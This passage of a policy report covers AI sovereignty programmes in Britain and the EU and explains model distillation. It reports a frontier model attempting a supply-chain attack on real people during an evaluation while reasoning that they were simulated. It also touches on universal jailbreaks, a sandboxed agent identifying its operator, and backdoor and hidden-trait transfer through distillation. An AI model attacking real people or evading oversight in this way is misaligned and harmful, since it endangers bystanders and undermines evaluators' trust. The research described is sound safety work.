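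AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview in April shows why early access to models is useful. Anthropic had warned that the model was unusually good at hacking. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted independent verification. AISI had early access, so it could test the model on the same kinds of hacking tasks it had given earlier models. It found that capabilities had continued to improve, and it later compared the open-weight models against this April jump. Without AISI's tests, ministers would have had to rely on the claims of Anthropic, which had a product to sell, or those of its critics.

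Permission to test a model is much narrower than permission to use it. In May, six weeks after Mythos first caused alarm, British banks still could not check their own systems with it. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing but the matter seemed to be caught up in a process with the US administration, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

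### Losing and regaining access

The June cut-off covered AISI's staff as well as British companies. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Downing Street lobbied for an exemption but had made little progress three days later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called Washington's approach volatile and warned that it undercut safety and governance worldwide. It is not publicly known whether AISI kept any private access during the 18-day cut-off, but the institute was testing Mythos 5 in July.

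During one of those July tests, a hacking evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated why in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, ran the model in it repeatedly, examined its reasoning, and asked it which targets were within the scope of the test.

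Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a belief that nobody was real can't explain all of its behaviour. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions that the test is simulated.

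The finding matters for every developer that excuses a model's conduct in a test because the model "knew" it was a test. It depended on testing Mythos 5 itself. A weaker British model would have been a poor substitute, since the researchers found the problem most marked in Mythos 5. The incident also reflects somewhat badly on AISI, because the attempt on real people arose from its own evaluation.

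AISI lost access again on 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI first, although it had let similar American bodies test it, according to Financial Times reporting cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so at first this looked like Anthropic's choice alone.

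By 25 September it looked like government policy. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the White House had asked companies to let American testers go first. A fortnight later, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, described an order to stop sharing new models with British officials. AISI could still do useful work if it received models a few weeks late, but a ban would leave it with no unreleased models to test. Neither the request nor the order is public, so it is unclear which account is right.

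Butcher reported on 11 October that the administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI had evidently lost access to Google DeepMind's models even though the company is headquartered in London.

### Testing or building

The case for testing is that the most dangerous abilities appear first in models that Britain doesn't make. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the risks do not stop at national borders and that no country can tackle them alone. Narayan has said that AISI works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before a model is in wide use. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* offers some support for this. The time AISI's testers needed to find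 a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The companies were working on their safeguards anyway, so AISI can't claim all of that improvement. Its testers also still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

AISI's influence is easier to see in London. In a November letter, it told the government that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed the uncertainty. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July, quoted that judgement to a parliamentary committee on 30 November when he called for an international agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that he has also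 offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Burnham spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two days before the hearing, and on the day of the hearing Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next stage of work on Anthropic's latest model. The Associated Press reported both events without linking them, and Anthropic may well have decided on the delay before Burnham called.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, makes the sharpest argument against relying on this route. He wrote in September that any British AI strategy that depends on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it has less and less reason to share unreleased models with another government's testers. The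 restoration of access in October counts against his view, though an American official could still withdraw what one minister's lobbying obtained.

McBride is right that access is fragile, but a British model would not replace it for safety work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can already study weaker models without anyone's permission. In April, for example, it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its own research platform, and the agent worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator. Lumen Sovereign would be one more weaker model to study. Building it would not help Britain learn what the next Mythos can do or give Britain a say over that model's release.

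In June, Narayan made the better argument for building a domestic model when he complained that Britain had not learned to treat a foreign cut-off as seriously as other threats to its sovereignty. His concern was continuity of service. The government plans to use frontier AI to defend Whitehall against cyberattacks, and an order like June's could disable those defences overnight. In that case, a domestic model that did the job tolerably would be worth having, and so would an open-weight model already installed on British servers.

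Researchers at the University of Surrey proposed a cheaper programme in response to the June order. They advise against trying to build a British frontier model and recommend running models locally, maintaining the supply of trained people, and negotiating guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The first two recommendations are sensible. The third would be worth more than the present arrangement, but it depends on the same American goodwill. Britain had signed Pax Silica six months before the cut-off, and Lutnick still gave it no exemption.

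Britain can pursue both routes at their present size. Cosine's allowance takes up a week of Isambard-AI's computing time, and nothing suggests that Washington restricted AISI because Britain was funding start-ups. Britain would struggle to do both if it made a serious attempt at the frontier. Isambard-AI would need nearly 14 months to perform as many operations as Sarvam's planned run, with every other user shut out, including the safety researchers.

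## The European Union's gigafactories, companies and joint laboratory

The European Union has promised to buy computing time at very large centres that companies have yet to build. It also encourages European companies to invest together, and it backs a research laboratory that seven member states launched on 2 December 2026. It does not pick teams to build models, as India does, or run a contest between them, as South Korea does. Nobody in this plan is responsible for training a general-purpose frontier model. If Europe gets one soon, it will most likely come from the French company Mistral.

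### Seven gigafactories

The EU already supports 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and small firms free advice and computing time on public supercomputers. *The European Union's AI Factories*, by the think tank interface, examined 13 of them and found that they suit research on medium-sized models but are too small to boost commercial AI across the EU. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has about as much computing capacity as 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An AI gigafactory must have at least three to four times as much.

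In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 latest-generation chips, according to Infostart's *Brutális pénzeket pumpál MI-fejlesztésbe az unió* (2025). The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. By then the plan had grown to seven sites and the public money had halved to €10 billion, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. The table gives the terms for each site from EuroHPC's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The chip and power figures are minimums, and the sums are maximums.

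| | Medium (four sites) | Large (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at opening (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips at full size (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion | €400 million | €800 million |

Bidders can install fewer chips if they are newer. In peak speed, 100,000 H100s equal about 40,000 of Nvidia's fastest Blackwells. If von der Leyen meant Blackwells, the minimum for even the largest sites is now less than half of what she announced.

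On the assumptions used earlier for Sarvam's cluster, a medium site at opening could perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, the same as Sarvam's planned run. A large site at full size could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same period. Such a site would need nearly five months to match Epoch's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, released in July 2025, and will probably not reach full size before 2029. Together the seven sites would need at least 930 megawatts.

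### Who pays, and for what

The EU presents the programme as worth more than €30 billion. About €10 billion would be public, split equally between the EU budget and national governments, and at least €20 billion would come from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) put the money committed at about €1 billion, the EU's contribution to the opening phase at all seven sites. National governments must at least match this, and some have not yet found the money. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which EU institutions had not yet agreed when the call opened. Euronews' November headline, *L’UE lance l’initiative AI Gigafactories* (2026), made the €30 billion look like a new step, but the figure appears to be the one from July.

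A consortium raises the capital, builds the site and must open it within 18 months of signing. The EU and the participating states pay only once the site is working, in instalments over five years, for a guaranteed share of its computing time. The EU's payments may not exceed 17 per cent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, so for a large site the consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. The consortium also bears the risk that other customers do not buy computing time. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that electricity generally costs more in Europe than in the United States or China.

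Those other customers matter because the public share is small. In the opening phase of a large site, the EU and the states would spend €400 million over five years. At the $3 to $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that would buy roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the time of 40,000 chips, though a bulk discount could raise the share. About 40 per cent of the purchase (50 per cent at a medium site) goes on ready-made services, such as hosted models for ministries and small firms. If a government wants the whole machine for a big training run, the operator only has to provide it on "a best-efforts basis".

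American cloud companies may well fill much of the rest. EuroHPC requires that an EU-controlled company coordinate each site and that the site screen all its users. But it allows large foreign cloud providers to become anchor customers, and the site's rules on data and jurisdiction need not apply to the services those providers sell from it. In a March 2026 letter, the European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, had warned that Europe would be "reinforcing the very dependencies it set out to overcome" if such firms dominated the consortia or took the publicly funded capacity. EuroHPC has largely addressed the concern about control, but it is not yet clear who will use the machines.

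The chips will be American too. After the EU–US trade deal, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, but the US Commerce Department can still refuse these companies export licences. EuroHPC wants gigafactories to have a European-controlled software stack within four years of opening, but it only encourages bidders to add European chips. A gigafactory would therefore protect its users against foreign demands for data much better than against a chip embargo.

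### Mistral and its industrial partners

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Its flagship model, Mistral Large 4, came out in autumn 2026 and ranks below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it must trail the best closed models by more than the 93 days that Raschka measured for Kimi.

In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, put €1.3 billion into a €1.7 billion funding round and became Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11 per cent. At its November 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in that much in about nine days. The partnership gives Mistral a wealthy European shareholder and a customer, but no chips, because ASML sells its machines to manufacturers such as TSMC. Mistral still has to buy its processors from Nvidia.

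Mistral is adding computing capacity without waiting for the gigafactories. In June 2025 Nvidia announced that Mistral would build a computing platform in France with 18,000 Blackwell systems in its first phase. If each system has one fast chip, the first phase would equal about 45,000 H100s, slightly more than a large gigafactory needs at opening. At the Paris summit on 2 December 2026, Mistral and ASML pledged to develop more computing capacity in Europe for training and running advanced models.

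They made the pledge jointly with Airbus, BMW, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulation, Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on a low-emission aircraft, and Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens will set up chip design centres. The leaders of six countries, including Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also signed the declaration, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. The French presidency, which was promoting its own summit, says the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. A further 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion in total, which is a better guide to what firms are ready to spend now.

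Mistral is also working with the physics laboratory CERN on what they call the largest foundation model in physics, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Such customers need a model they can adapt to their own data, and often one they can run themselves. Mistral can serve them without ranking first on any general index, but it will lose them if its models fall too far behind.

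The Commission is also preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could buy shares in companies working on AI, chips and satellite communications. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, puts its size at €50 billion and argues that the EU meets its targets when it buys an asset or guarantees a market and misses them when it relies on private money, as this fund would. The gigafactories fall between the two, because public buyers guarantee a market for only a small part of what each site will have to sell.

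### The joint laboratory

Public institutions in Europe have already trained language models on a small scale. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, began in February 2025 with €37.4 million to build open models for all the EU's official languages. That budget would not cover the chip rental for one training run like Sarvam's. The project's early releases were small single-language models that help researchers compare training data.

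Switzerland, which is not an EU member, got further with Apertus. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Apertus was well short of the frontier, but outsiders can check its development in far more detail than Upstage's audience could check Solar's.

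The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) would have far more computing power than either. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission at the Paris summit. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a pool of public computing capacity and private investment for a new research laboratory.

The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners have promised €800 million of it over five years. The founding partners include AMD, the American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. They will contribute money, computing time and engineering help, but the launch statement does not specify how much is cash.

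The seven states are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, which would take about 11,400 chips running continuously. That is a fifth of the roughly 57,000 GPUs that, according to Axner (2026), EuroHPC's public supercomputers had in January or would soon receive. At the rental prices assumed earlier, the five years of GPU-hours would cost $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. This is more than the whole sum announced, so the French presidency either priced them much lower or left most of them out of that sum.

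If the chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, one year's hours would come to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took a twenty-fifth of that to train, so the laboratory could train a good open-weight model by the standards of early 2026. Matching Grok 4's training compute would take its entire allocation for three and a half years. The laboratory would also need enough of the hours on one machine at the same time, and the states have not said which sites will supply them.

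EFAI keeps the public machines and the research in separate bodies. The states are setting up a consortium to hold the computing capacity, using the European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form that lets several governments own something jointly. The consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit European company, which will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among those projects. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the director, the first research topics and the rules for allocating public resources. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher at the Max Planck network, and Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich.

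Press accounts disagree about whether EFAI aims to build frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a joint laboratory for "frontier AI models" that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Hürriyet Daily News reported that its aim was to foster start-ups. Libnanews and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* both describe research beyond today's large language models. The topics include new learning methods, tools that speed up scientific work, and models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action.

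The more detailed accounts are more convincing, because EFAI plans to fund work too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. It is therefore a bet that a different kind of model will matter. If it succeeds, Europe could be early in a new field, but for years EFAI would not help Europe in a cut-off like the one in June. The founders promise open science and hope for spin-off companies, and they have not decided on what terms they will publish models or weights.

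### Which race Europe could win

The blueprint that Jim Hagemann Snabe gave the Commission on 30 November shifts the emphasis to the use of AI, although its counts of Europe's notable models and computing capacity, given earlier, are bleak. The Commission had expected it in March 2027 but brought it forward because AI was moving so fast, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). The blueprint names six priority sectors (healthcare, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics) and sets out ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months. To make them work, Snabe wants simpler rules, easier data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted finance. He said Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

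Two days later, at the end of the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron said that "we can win this race". Von der Leyen had similarly argued in February 2025 that the race was only beginning and the frontier kept moving. Models have advanced a long way since then, and three American companies still make the most capable ones.

The blueprint's target shows how hard it would be for Europe to win the competition in AI models. To raise its share of global computing capacity from 5 to 15 per cent, Europe would need more than three times its current capacity even if the rest of the world stopped building. The blueprint compares Europe's current capacity with the 2.4 gigawatts of two American sites. If Europe now has about that much, the seven gigafactories at their minimum size would add about 40 per cent.

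Macron's claim is easier to defend for industry. Siemens, BMW and Airbus have machines, engineers and data that no AI company has, and a specialised model can beat a general one at its own task, as Fractal's medical model reportedly did in India. But general models keep improving and may take over the specialised tasks. European factories that adopt AI quickly through American APIs will also have more to lose from the next cut-off than they had in June. Snabe's advice is therefore safest for firms that run models on their own hardware, which gives European governments a reason to care whether Mistral keeps publishing good weights.

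### Building as a bloc

South Korea's ministry could launch its contest and choose its teams within a few months. The EU took about 17 months to go from von der Leyen's announcement to a call for tenders, and in that time the member states had to amend EuroHPC's founding regulation.

Early interest was high, with 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries by June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). Bids have been slower to arrive. EuroHPC moved the deadline from 12 November 2026 to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The delay alone is weak evidence of declining interest, because bidders for large contracts tend to file at the last moment.

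The next delay came on 5 November, when EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bidders for the large sites now have until 30 December. Spain is preparing a bid for one of the large sites with Telefónica, Banco Santander and others.

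Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable but said that the member states had asked for it, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. The smaller sites had attracted countries whose parliaments still had to approve the funding. Jan Kavalírek, who works on a Czech bid, told Lupa.cz that yet another unexpected delay did not look very professional. A consortium that signs in spring 2027 and takes the full 18 months will open in autumn 2028, after Snabe's window has closed.

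National governments also expect something at home for their money. Under guidance that EuroHPC JU wrote before the call, a state's pledge lapses if no site in that state wins, although the state may choose to support a site elsewhere. EuroHPC JU expects sites in at least seven countries (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). A finance minister can defend €100 million for a data centre at home much more easily than the same sum for one abroad, so spreading the sites across countries is partly necessary to raise the money.

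Dividing the chips among seven consortia reduces the size of the largest possible training run. During pre-training, thousands of chips must exchange results after every step, so they need very fast links, and operators usually put them in one place. Companies have trained single models across several data centres, but in those cases one owner planned the whole system. At full size the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents in total. In one cluster these could perform 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, nearly four times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The largest run any single consortium could manage is about a sixth the size of that single-cluster run.

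This matters less than it would have two years ago. If SemiAnalysis is right that pre-training is now a small part of a developer's work, most of that work can be split across sites more easily. A would-be European frontier developer would most lack a single organisation able to decide how to use all seven sites, and the tender does not create one.

Pooling still has advantages. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion, which is more than most member states would spend on one alone. Eighteen countries buying together offer investors a steadier customer than any one country would, and the Commission could approach three chip makers on behalf of every bidder. Sites of 120 or 150 megawatts are easier to connect to a power grid than one site of nearly a gigawatt. With seven sites in seven countries, a change of government or a blocked permit in one country would not stop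 the others.

Smaller groups of EU states can pool resources without waiting for all 27 members. The seven EFAI states did so, and have left their consortium open to others. They have yet to choose a director, establish the two legal bodies or reserve any computing time, but plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

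## How distillation works and what it saves

The national programmes in South Korea, India, Britain and the EU all have far fewer chips than the American leaders. Distillation, which trains a weaker student model on the replies of a stronger teacher model, lets such developers benefit from computing that others have paid for.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. The three Google researchers had models that were too large and slow to offer to many users, and wanted small ones that made nearly the same predictions. They pointed out that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers also contain information. An image classifier that is sure it sees a BMW still gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. Those ratios show how the model generalises, and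 the label "BMW" leaves them out.

A model first computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z is the logit of answer i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly, which makes the small values large enough to learn from. During distillation the teacher and the student use the same high temperature, and training minimises

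$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + \lambda\,(-\log \hat{q}_c)$$

where p is the teacher's softened probability for answer i, q is the student's, and q̂ is the student's probability for the correct answer c at a temperature of 1. The weight λ sets how much the correct answer counts, and low values usually worked best. The factor T² compensates for softening, which otherwise shrinks the first term's effect on training.

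Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens can follow. The teacher's logits are 6 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 0 for the third token. The student's are 3, 3 and 0, so it gives Canberra and Sydney the same probability.

| Next token | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 95.0% | 66.5% | 42.2% |
| Sydney | 4.7% | 24.5% | 42.2% |
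| Toronto | 0.2% | 9.0% | 15.5% |

The sum in the first term is 0.952. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.9 × 9 × 0.952 + 0.1 × 0.718, or about 7.8. It would fall to 6.7 if the student matched the teacher exactly. A student trained only on the right answer would learn to push the probabilities of both Sydney and Toronto towards zero. The teacher's probabilities keep Sydney nearly three times as likely as Toronto, so the student also learns that Sydney is the more sensible mistake.

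Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained on the labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single number in the smaller network, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, although its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the large network had assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

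### Learning from text alone

A customer who uses a model through an API gets text, without the full set of probabilities. In the Australian example, someone who asked 1,000 times would see Canberra about 950 times, Sydney 47 times and Toronto twice, and would have paid for 1,000 replies to estimate three probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, therefore says that the original form of distillation is impossible with such models. What people now call distillation is mostly ordinary training on the teacher's text, which *SODA* (2026) describes as the dominant method when the teacher is closed. The student minimises the same loss as in pre-training, with the teacher's replies in place of internet text.

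The teacher model's reply may contain only the answer or also the reasoning behind it. The student model learns more when the reasoning is included because it is trained on every step. OpenAI's API does not show a model's reasoning by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks replies without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

The teacher can also grade the student's replies in reinforcement learning, so the student trains only on its own output. Lambert doubts this adds much, because model-written grades are messy and the strongest models cost too much to use on every attempt. *SODA* also describes an adversarial variant, in which a second model learns to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and the student is rewarded for replies that the second model mistakes for the teacher's.

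Distillation differs from other kinds of borrowing because it passes on only what the teacher model's replies show. A developer who fine-tunes published weights, as Sarvam did with Mistral Small, starts from the model itself, and a thief who copied secret weights would have the whole model without any training. A company that trains a cheap model on synthetic data from its own larger one uses the same technique as a company distilling a competitor's model, but no outsider's terms of use apply.

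A model trained on scraped web pages can learn from other models, because the web now contains a great deal of their output. DeepSeek pre-trained the base for its reasoning model R1 on web pages and e-books. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

### What a thousand solutions can teach

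Early results were poor. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation improved a model's style and how well it followed instructions but did little for its factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing the difference.

Training on worked reasoning produced much larger gains. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected a Google Gemini model's solutions to 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 hard and varied questions with their solutions. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 26.7 per cent to 50.0. It reached 56.7 when the model was also made to keep reasoning each time it was about to stop.

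The teacher scored 60.0, one problem ahead of the student, and two of the nine problems the student gained came from the extra thinking time, not from distillation. The student gained less on doctoral-level science questions, rising from 49.0 to 59.6. Only 53.6 per cent of the teacher's 1,000 solutions were correct. Training on all 59,000 examples was not much better than training on the selected 1,000, while training on 1,000 chosen at random was much worse. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) also found that students learn more from each difficult example.

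A student that learns this much from so little, and partly from wrong answers, probably had most of the ability already. DeepSeek's researchers similarly argue from their own work that pre-trained models have a lot of unused potential for reasoning. The worked solutions seem to teach the model to reason at length with what it already knows. This makes pre-training more important, and a country with a weak base model would get less from the same 1,000 solutions.

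More data does help when there is far more of it. DeepSeek trained an Alibaba model of the same size on about 800,000 samples from R1, and it scored 72.6 on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead used large-scale reinforcement learning on a model of that size, the model scored only 47.0, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project step by step.

### What stays behind

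A stronger teacher model does not always produce a stronger student. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained one small model with three different teachers. In this method, the student writes and the teacher corrects. Before training, the student averaged 41.6 per cent on three mathematics competitions. It rose to 56.6 with a teacher that scored 60.5, closing 80 per cent of the gap. It reached only 49.4 with the strongest teacher, which scored 71.1, and 43.5 with a third, which scored 62.0. Lambert also reports that in practice the most useful teacher is often a smaller and unexpected model.

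Distillation can improve a model on one task while making it worse on others. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) distilled several versions of a science model into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Plain distillation raised the Qwen model's score on the target task from 19.3 to 31.3. An overly specialised teacher produced the best score on that task but severe losses on others. A more balanced specialist gave a similar gain of 13.4 points without those losses.

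Students also resemble their teachers less than their replies suggest. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), a judge model tried to tell a Qwen student's replies from its teacher's. Distillation roughly halved the judge's advantage, from 0.158 to 0.081. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can change a model's fairness and social biases in ways that ordinary benchmarks miss.

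### Hidden traits

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and then had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers began to name the same animal as its favourite. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered sequences. The share of one Qwen student's replies that named Donald Trump was 78 per cent, against 0.06 per cent for a control student. A statistical test could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so filtering the data would not have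 helped. The effect was weaker with chess moves than with numbers, weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

This study is limited evidence of a danger to national programmes, because every student started from the same model as its teacher. The results do not show that traits would pass from Claude, for example, to an unrelated Indian model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the transfer of traits to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their reproduction does not answer that objection.

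The effect also occurs with data other than meaningless numbers. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that preferences passed through worked solutions to school mathematics problems, even though the researchers had removed every mention of the preferred thing. The student models' mathematics scores stayed within one percentage point of the controls', so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the transferred preferences.

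Deliberately planted behaviour seems to transfer less well through text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse requests whenever a secret trigger appeared. Students trained only on the teacher's text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on its probabilities could inherit considerably more. A developer distilling an open-weight model can use all its probabilities, which gives the student more information but also raises the risk that it inherits a backdoor.

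Broad tendencies passed from teacher to student may matter more than backdoors. *Imprinting* (2026) uses the term for a shift in a student's behaviour that depends on which teacher wrote its training data, and examines how such students act when a task conflicts with human welfare. Two teachers may solve the same problem correctly and still pass on different habits.

### What the data costs

DeepSeek's R1 training set makes a convenient example, because the company published its size. It has 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. At OpenAI's and Anthropic's top price of $40 per million output tokens, writing that much text once would cost

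$$4{,}310 \times \$40 \approx \$172{,}000$$

The actual cost would be higher because DeepSeek sampled several attempts at each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. If half the attempts were usable, the cost would double to about $345,000.

A follower can instead produce the data itself. The table below assumes that it uses its own light model at 60 cents per million tokens, the price at which Sarvam sells DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It also assumes that the light model's attempts are as long as the teacher's and that a program can check which are right. The last row assumes that experts write one solution an hour for $50.

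| Source of the 804,745 samples | Cost |
|---|---|
| Frontier API, half of attempts usable | $345,000 |
| Own model, half usable | $5,200 |
| Own model, one in 100 usable | $259,000 |
| Own model, one in 1,000 usable | $2.6 million |
| Human experts | $40 million |

Distillation is more than a hundred times cheaper than using human experts, but it is cheaper than using the follower's own model only when that model succeeds less than about once in 133 attempts. So buying a frontier model's answers makes sense for problems at the edge of what the follower's model can do, and wastes money on problems it already solves now and then. Lambert reaches much the same view from experience, and expects distillation to be most useful when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. Buying answers is also worth more where no program can check them,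 as with most writing, because the follower cannot sort its own model's good attempts from bad.

Real distillation programmes use more data than R1's. Lambert's Olmo 3 team trained on 20 billion tokens. He estimates that the exchanges Anthropic accuses two Chinese companies of having with Claude came to 150–400 billion tokens. At $40 per million tokens, those would cost $6 million to $16 million, at most about a tenth of what Sarvam expects to spend on its trillion-parameter model. This is probably an overestimate, since some of the tokens were prompts, which cost less.

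Reports of far lower costs include only the last training step. CNBC's *How DeepSeek used distillation to train its artificial intelligence model* reported in February 2025 that researchers had made a reasoning model for less than $50. The model was s1, and its seven chip-hours of training would cost $21 to $35 at the rental prices assumed earlier. These figures exclude what Alibaba had already spent on the base model and Google on the teacher model.

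### Why it helps followers more than leaders

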